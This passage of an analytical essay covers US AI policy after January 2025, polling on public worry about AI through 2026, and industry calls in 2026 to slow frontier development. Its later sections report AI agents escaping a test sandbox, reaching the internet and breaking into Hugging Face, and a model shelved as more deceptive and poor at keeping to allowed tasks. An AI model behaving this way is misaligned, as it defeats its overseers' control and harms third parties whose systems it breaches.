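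President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous summer, and Trump didn't need Congress to do it because Biden had issued the policy as an executive order. Three days later Trump signed another order calling for the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. In June the American testing institute dropped the word "safety" from its name.

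All of this happened while public worry held steady. In Pew Research Center surveys, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Trump had won the 2024 election largely on prices and immigration, and few voters chose a president for his views on computing thresholds, so he had little electoral reason to keep the order. But companies that wanted fewer rules, and officials who feared that China would overtake the United States, cared a great deal about it.

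In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI, as part of a large budget bill. State governors and attorneys general of both parties objected, as did child-safety campaigners, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That left California free to try again, and on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. Unlike the earlier bill, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation, and the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a single fine can cost a company at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which was much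 easier to support than the earlier one.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence rather than a six-month pause. It defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, and wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry. The nanotechnology experiments with mixed advocates suggest that such a varied list of signers was sensible. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this statement either. On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order could not by itself repeal SB 53 or any other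 state law.

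## Does learning about AI make people more worried? Evidence from 2021–2026

In November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 37 per cent of American adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2026 the figure was 52 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78 per cent of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

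People can learn about AI by finding out how it works, using it, following the news, or deciding how far to trust the companies that build it. These may not all have the same effect on worry, so learning more about AI does not necessarily make people more worried.

### The jump of 2023

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
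| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between two surveys less than eight months apart. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the exact dates and questions. In 2021 Pew introduced AI as computer programs that learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech. It had dropped that description by December 2022, so the wording was the same before and after the jump.

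The December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT came out, so the release itself had hardly changed the answers yet. Over the following months, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction. The timing fits the idea that news made people worry. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also reports that opinion shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and has changed little since, so the cause was probably not peculiar to the United States.

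But the timing can't prove that the news was responsible. In those months, millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time, and teachers began finding essays written by chatbots in their marking. Pew's totals don't show whether the people who followed the news were the ones who became concerned.

The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50 and 52 per cent after 2023. It should have kept rising if alarming news steadily made people more worried. Perhaps the people whom news could worry were already worried. Their worry may also have deepened undetected, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give Pew the same answer both times.

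### Young adults

The total has been steady since 2023 because large changes in two age groups cancelled each other out. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 42 per cent in 2023 and 55 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026. The figures for age groups are less precise than the total, which has a margin of error of 1.8 points, but these changes are probably too large to be due to chance.

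Worry about work is the most obvious explanation for the rise among the young. The share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 81 per cent of people born between 1997 and 2008 expected fewer job opportunities. Yet only 26 per cent of employed people in that generation were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, slightly fewer than among all workers. The two results are easier to reconcile because Quinnipiac put the second question only to people with jobs, which excluded graduates who couldn't find a first one.

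Young adults worry about more than work. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that they also drove a rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education.

People of all ages tend to be gloomier about the country than about themselves. In February 2026, 40 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31 per cent expected it to have a negative effect on them (Pew Research Center, *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026). People know their own lives directly but know the country mostly through the news, so this gap is weak evidence that news adds to worry.

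### Worried users

Americans who use AI every day are almost as worried about it as those who don't, which is not what we would expect if people feared AI because it was unfamiliar. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. It found that 72 per cent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024, and that more than a quarter used AI every day. Of these daily users, 48 per cent said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all the adults surveyed. This implies a figure of about 51 per cent for those who did not use AI daily.

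In another survey, using AI seemed to make a very large difference. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 31 per cent of daily users said worse, compared with 65 per cent of people who never used AI in their personal lives.

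The two results are compatible because NORC asked people to make a prediction, while Rutgers asked how they felt. A programmer may think that AI will improve the world on balance and still worry when it does her job well.

NORC's result is also poor evidence that using AI makes people optimistic, since people who expect good things from AI are more likely to try it. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other, which is plausible. A better test would compare workers whose employers have introduced AI with similar workers whose employers have not. There should be enough workers in the first group, because nearly a third of employed people told Rutgers that their job required them to use AI.

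The polling trend also makes it hard to attribute much of the change in opinion to people using AI. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Use grew throughout, so it can't by itself explain both the fall and the rise. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025, while the overall share was still falling, and reached 47 per cent in 2026.

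### What people know and what they think they know

The headline of Wilkins (2026), *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, suggests that learning about AI makes people more hostile to it. The article's summary claims only that familiarity and hostility rose together, which is also all the evidence shows. On familiarity, Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2026.

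Comparing people within a single poll gives more complicated results. Quinnipiac asked respondents how much they felt they knew about AI and broke down their other answers by that self-assessment.

| How much people say they know | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very excited | Expect more harm than good in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 12% | 54% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 7% | 53% |
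| Just some | 35% | 83% | 4% | 55% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 3% | 61% |

The first column of figures supports the headline, but the last column contradicts it, because people who say they know the least are the most likely to expect harm. People who say they know a great deal are the most likely to be very concerned and also the most likely to be very excited. Claimed knowledge seems to go with strong opinions of either kind, as it did in the research on modified food.

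The 19-point gap between the top and bottom of the first column is probably real, though its margin of error is roughly 11 points because only about 200 people said they knew a great deal. Age doesn't explain the gap, since younger people claim more knowledge but are no more likely to be very concerned. Politics explains a little of it. Republicans claimed less knowledge and were less concerned than Democrats and independents, but this would produce a gap of only about 3 points if the three groups were equally large.

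People's own accounts of how much they know about AI are also a poor guide to their actual knowledge. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 per cent, about the same as random guessing. Daily users averaged 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all respondents.

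Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's actual knowledge of AI in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In data from many countries and six further studies, people who scored lower were generally more willing to use AI, contrary to the deficit model, which predicts that those who understand it least will be the most reluctant. Lower scorers were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, and their willingness did not come from thinking it more capable or more ethical. The pattern was strongest for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as giving emotional support. It reversed for tasks such as analysing test results, where people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

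This is good evidence against the deficit model, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worry. People can lose interest in AI after learning how it works without becoming afraid of it. Tully and colleagues also measured what people already knew rather than teaching them anything, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result.

General anxiety is one such difference. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans from a Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most alarmed group made up 29 per cent. On the whole, the more a group worried about AI, the worse it rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in its own community. Reading about AI can't have taught people to worry about drunk driving, so part of the difference between worried and unworried people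 must come from their temperament, outlook or where they live.

### A seven-country study of regulation

Knowledge is more clearly linked to support for regulation, which people can hold without being worried. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

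Lundgren and Tallberg counted people as knowledgeable if they could pick out face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (convincing fake recordings) as something people fear from AI. The roughly 23 per cent who got all three right scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation than everyone else. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

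Each of these figures is adjusted for the other and for country, age, education and income. Knowledgeable people therefore wanted regulation somewhat more than others who saw the same amount of risk, which suggests that knowledge can increase support for rules without first making people afraid. Support was lowest among people who placed themselves exactly halfway between risk and opportunity, perhaps because many of them had no strong views about AI. The whole model explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in support for regulation.

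The study also contained an experiment on which rules people prefer. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three pairs each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and chose one proposal from each pair. A computer randomly set whether each proposal aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

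| Change in the chance that people chose a proposal, in percentage points | Workplace | Policing | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Governments instead of technology firms | +0.6 | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| International instead of national | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. These figures slightly understate the preference for safety, because in 43 per cent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people could not choose between aims. Where the aims differed, people chose the safer proposal about 61 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.125 ÷ (2 × 0.57) ≈ 0.61). That is a clear majority, but because protection "against AI harms" is a hard phrase to vote against, the 39 per cent who chose innovation instead are a large minority.

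The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between them. About 39 per cent of all respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only radio and TikTok in a list of news sources. Excluding these respondents made little difference to the results.

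In this study, people who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly had a stronger preference for rules aimed at safety. This recalls the role of dread in older research on nuclear power. Knowledgeable people preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else, but they had a stronger preference for having governments rather than firms write the rules.

Seeing AI as dangerous does not always make people want less of it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. They expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less willing to let their armed forces use it, but found them more willing. Some may have reasoned that if AI is dangerous, their own side should have it, as Szilard did about the atomic bomb in 1939.

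### Headlines about catastrophe

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals people saw but not their knowledge of AI, so their experiment can't show what makes people worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came closer in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people, chosen at random, read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity. Others read headlines about its benefits or about harms it was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation.

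The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe. They did not reduce concern about present harms, although critics of the 2023 letters had feared they would. People in every group worried considerably more about present harms than about the end of humanity.

This is the best evidence that news can cause worry about AI, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. It doesn't show how much of the 14-point jump in 2023 came from the news. Suppose one alarming headline persuades 3 people in 100 to call themselves concerned. Five such headlines would raise the share by 15 points if each persuaded a different 3 people, but by only 3 points if they all persuaded the same people. Pew's figures stayed flat after 2023, which suggests that the effects of alarming news do not simply add up.

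The headlines also changed a specific worry, that AI might wipe out humanity. People who read them may rate that danger higher without feeling any worse about AI in daily life, which is what Pew asks about.

### Trust in the companies

Gallup found in 2026 that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent the year before. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 per cent over the same period, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. The share of this age group who thought AI did more harm than good also rose by 11 points, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13. These changes may have a shared cause or separate ones, or some may have caused others.

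Trust alone can't explain the overall trend. Americans still trusted businesses with AI more in 2026 than in 2023, but they were about as likely in both years to say that AI did more harm than good.

Quinnipiac asked Americans more directly about who is leading the development of AI. Only 5 per cent thought the leaders were people or organisations representing their interests, while 47 per cent thought the leaders did not represent them and 46 per cent said they did not know enough to say. People who claimed to know more about AI mostly differed from the rest in having made up their minds. Among those who claimed to know a great deal, 64 per cent felt unrepresented, compared with 29 per cent of those who knew hardly anything. But only 1 per cent of those who knew hardly anything felt represented, so nearly everyone in that group who gave an opinion felt unrepresented too. If the same thing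 happens to a person who learns about AI over time, learning leads people who had no opinion to feel unrepresented, and it rarely destroys trust because there was little to begin with.

Attitudes to AI also seem to depend on who holds political power. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans told Rutgers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans, while the national figure had barely moved. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president is a simpler explanation for the swap than learning about AI, since it is hard to think of a fact that would reassure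 Republicans and alarm Democrats to the same degree. Majorities of both parties still told Rutgers that they wanted strict regulation.

### How the question changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of American opinion on AI and finds more people negative than positive in every one. The size of the majority depended heavily on the wording, and above all on whether people could choose a middle answer. The table shows this effect in questions from Pew, Gallup, Annenberg, NORC and Quinnipiac, in that order.

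| Question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% (equally) | 9% |
| Does AI do more harm than good? | 39% | 52% (equal amounts) | 9% |
| What effect will AI have on the United States over ten years? | 42% | 32% (equally positive and negative) | 17% |
| Will AI make society better or worse over 20 years? | 54% | 9% (no difference) | 37% |
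| Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% | none offered | 34% |

One American in eleven appeared to have a good opinion of AI in the first two results, compared with about one in three in the last two. Many of the people in the middle evidently lean positive when a pollster makes them choose. NORC's question is a useful check because it does offer a middle answer, "It will not make much difference", but that answer suits only the few people who think AI is unimportant. People who expect both large benefits and large harms still have to choose between them.

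Answers also depend on which effects of AI people are asked about. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent that it would make life worse. This looks like an exception to Roser's title, though more people in the same survey expected harmful side effects than valuable ones. Annenberg found that 57 per cent expected AI to be good for medical research and 19 per cent expected it to be good for the economy.

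Polls about AI are worded in so many ways that one can probably be found to show that the public loves AI or hates it. GovAI's earlier review, *What does the public think about AI*, reported mixed evidence on whether positive or negative views were more common. Even good polls that keep the same wording from year to year can show different trends. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of negative answers fell by nine percentage points in Gallup's polls and by two in Pew's. Gallup asked what AI does and Pew asked how it makes people feel, so opinions of what AI does may have improved more than feelings about it.

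### Nervous countries and excited countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI, but people in several other English-speaking countries are also anxious about it. Across the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, 50 per cent of people said that products and services using AI made them nervous and 51 per cent said they made them excited. Often the same people said both. In Britain 62 per cent were nervous and only 29 per cent excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand are also among the more anxious countries.

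Gallup has found something similar and calls it the "Paradox of the Worried West". Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about the future. This can be true even if users are less gloomy than non-users, as NORC found in America. Suppose that half the people in a rich country use AI, and that 60 per cent of users and 70 per cent of non-users are worried. In a poorer country, a quarter use it, and 30 per cent of users and 40 per cent of non-users are worried. Users are less worried than non-users in both countries, but 65 per cent of people in the rich country are worried, against 37.5 per cent in the poorer one, so something besides AI use must make the rich country more anxious.

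Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) attributes Americans' attitudes to distrust, particularly a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". The survey does not test this explanation against others. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest a different explanation for China and India, where people gave safety less weight than elsewhere. People may be more willing to accept risks for the sake of growth in countries where many still hope to become much better off. American workers also seem to benefit less from AI, or at least to notice less benefit. Half said it had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62 per cent across the 32 countries.

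In Britain, the share of people excited about AI products fell by eight points in a year. Ipsos thinks this may be because AI has not lived up to the claims made for it. The fall may therefore reflect people who are disappointed by how little AI does as well as people who fear it will do too much, and the figure does not distinguish between them.

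## AI company heads ask for a slower pace, 2026

In January 2026, eight months before he asked the AI industry to slow down, Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company refused to build it, others would do so almost as quickly. He added that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had a way to make them stop.

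Amodei also blamed money, since AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. Even modest proposals, such as limits on selling advanced chips abroad, had mostly failed in Washington. He called this a trap, because AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly restrain it. He thought that some who warned of disaster in 2023 and 2024 had made matters worse by sounding quasi-religious and provoking a backlash. By 2026 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks, although Amodei believed that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

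He did see room for a little restraint, in that the democracies could deny their rivals chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Much of this resembles Jacques Ellul's point that a firm or country that holds back loses to one that doesn't. The argument is also convenient for someone who sells AI, since it is hard to blame a company for building what a rival was about to build anyway.

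### Incidents and a resignation

In early June, Anthropic called for companies to slow or suspend AI development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier is the most capable current AI models and the companies that build them. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A copy of the list of signers in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 entries by 28 July. Amodei was among the signers, and 267 others, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

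Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that by 2 August both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other systems. In the best-known case, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Amodei later wrote that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some agents sacrificing themselves so that the group could succeed. This phrase describes the agents' behaviour, which would be just as dangerous if they felt no devotion.

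OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in August, after finding that its next one, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *AI+* (2026) noted that days earlier Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks, on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

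On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on the first stage of training AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, a personal judgement because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

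The Anthropic researcher's resignation mattered mainly as publicity, since the company could presumably replace one person. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) credits the resignation with bringing the safety debate to the public's attention that week.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Washington time on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., though Hassabis added that the details needed work. Berkowitz also reports that Altman had put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public that year because the company had too much safety work to do. Delaying the sale cost more than posting a statement, but it did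 not slow the development of any model.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this process, which Irving John Good described in 1965, recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. A more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage, and Amodei thought every company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

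His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee (ABC News listed offices, badges and company laptops) so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

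Amodei had seen little sense in the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, but he now wanted a slower pace. He said the question had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly, so studying them to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 misbehaved in ways that researchers could examine. If researchers used the time well, an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

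This is almost exactly the Collingridge dilemma. A pause in 2023 would have cost the companies little, because they had fewer customers and less money at stake, but researchers would have learned little from it. By the time they had something to learn, a pause was expensive. However, Amodei's argument overlooks that governments could have used the time to start work on an agreed way to check what companies were training. None existed in 2023, and the work did not depend on what the models could do.

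Extra time is also less useful if nobody knows how to use it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without arguing that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan for superintelligence makes the complaint harder to dismiss. Research on today's models could still produce a plan. It could also show convincingly that a plan is a long way off, which would be a strong argument for slowing down further.

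### The lead over China

Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allowed. If they slowed more, Chinese projects would overtake them.

That lead looks short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from test scores that on 3 December the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best models American companies were selling. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead may be longer, and restrictions on chips might lengthen it. But three months is a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Unless the lead is several times longer than it appears, an agreement among American companies would give him little of that time, and he would need China to slow down too.

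ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements that Amodei thought governments might reach, starting with the easiest. They could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. Amodei argued that each side would lose little strategically by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

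The comparison with nuclear arms control is good on incentives but weak on verification. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a photograph of a data centre will not show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing a better model. The difficulty of verification may also be why the 1963 test ban left underground explosions legal.

The US government was not seeking such an agreement. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. When asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. He said the country could put up guardrails, but that "whoever wins AI wins".

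### Zuckerberg and the prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together.

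A public promise to slow down doesn't change these numbers, but a fine of 2 for racing would. If its rival slowed down, a company would get 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival raced, it would get 0 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Both companies would therefore slow down. Somebody would have to detect the racing and collect the fine. Evaluators inside the companies could help detect it, but they have no power to fine anyone.

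Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in effect denied that the companies were in this position. He argued that a company that releases a dangerous model risks "significant liability", so it already has good reason to move at a safe pace. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and he pointed out that it had not asked everyone else to go first (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, went further and said they should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

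The Muse delay does show that a company can wait several months without an agreement. But customers and courts mainly punish companies for products that people have bought, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Liability is also a weak deterrent to very large harms. If an accident would cause $500 billion of damage and the company responsible could pay only $100 billion, it has no financial reason to worry about the other $400 billion.

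### Sacks and Karpf on self-regulation

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March and still chaired the president's council on science and technology, agreed that liability was enough. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that since they were the frontier, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks objected that they wanted the government to exempt them from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replace product liability with an approval process. He wrote that if they did not slow down voluntarily, everyone would know they had been after regulatory capture all along.

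Antitrust law forbids many agreements among competitors to hold back their products, so Sacks's recommendation was legally risky. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Constantin notes that the plaintiffs' argument matched Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out (*Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, 2026). Altman had said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption. A company can run its own tests without one, but an agreement among companies on how fast to develop AI may need one.

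Some evidence supports the suspicion that the companies wanted rules only on their own terms. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. That same month, ABC News reported, OpenAI endorsed common testing requirements and independent assessment under federal law. A company can consistently prefer one national rule to many state ones, but OpenAI would be more believable if it had supported the audits proposed in the states.

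Karpf thought that Amodei was sincere but should not design the rules, because Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and would benefit from every part of the plan. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors work only because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He had seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job there, and one with equal pay would depend on money from the industry's backers. He expected the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

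The gene-splicing rules of the 1970s support Karpf's main point, since a public funder could take away the grants of biologists who broke them. But Karpf makes Amodei's plan sound more voluntary than it was, because Amodei asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators too. The same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national testing law that could block unsafe models. Amodei's plan would give Anthropic a role in writing the rules, which is a danger, but the testing law would also give the government power over Anthropic.

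### The autumn polls

In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) called distrust of the industry the critical barrier to overseeing it. A later Quinnipiac University poll, published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
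| Which concerns you more: people using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents harming it? | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What should American AI companies do? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

On 8 October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. A larger majority, 77 per cent, told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop, perhaps because two of the four possible answers favoured a slower pace.

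Americans therefore wanted roughly what the company heads said they wanted, but distrusted them. Coxon and Amodei had spent September warning about machines that escape control, while Americans worried more, by 52 to 33 per cent, about what other people would do with AI. A slower pace would help with both dangers, but misuse also calls for measures that have little to do with pace, such as preventing criminals from using existing models.

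In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent at the end of September, a difference well within sampling error. Between the two polls, several of the people building AI had warned that it might destroy humanity. Perhaps most Americans had already made up their minds, or perhaps they regard extinction and daily life as separate subjects. The second explanation fits the experiments in which headlines about catastrophe raised worry about catastrophe specifically. Quinnipiac had not asked about human survival in March, so its polls can't show whether that fear grew.

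### Releases and spending after the call

Sacks had dared the companies to slow down without help, and OpenAI soon did so with one model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that it would not. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, another sign that the companies meant some of what they had said.

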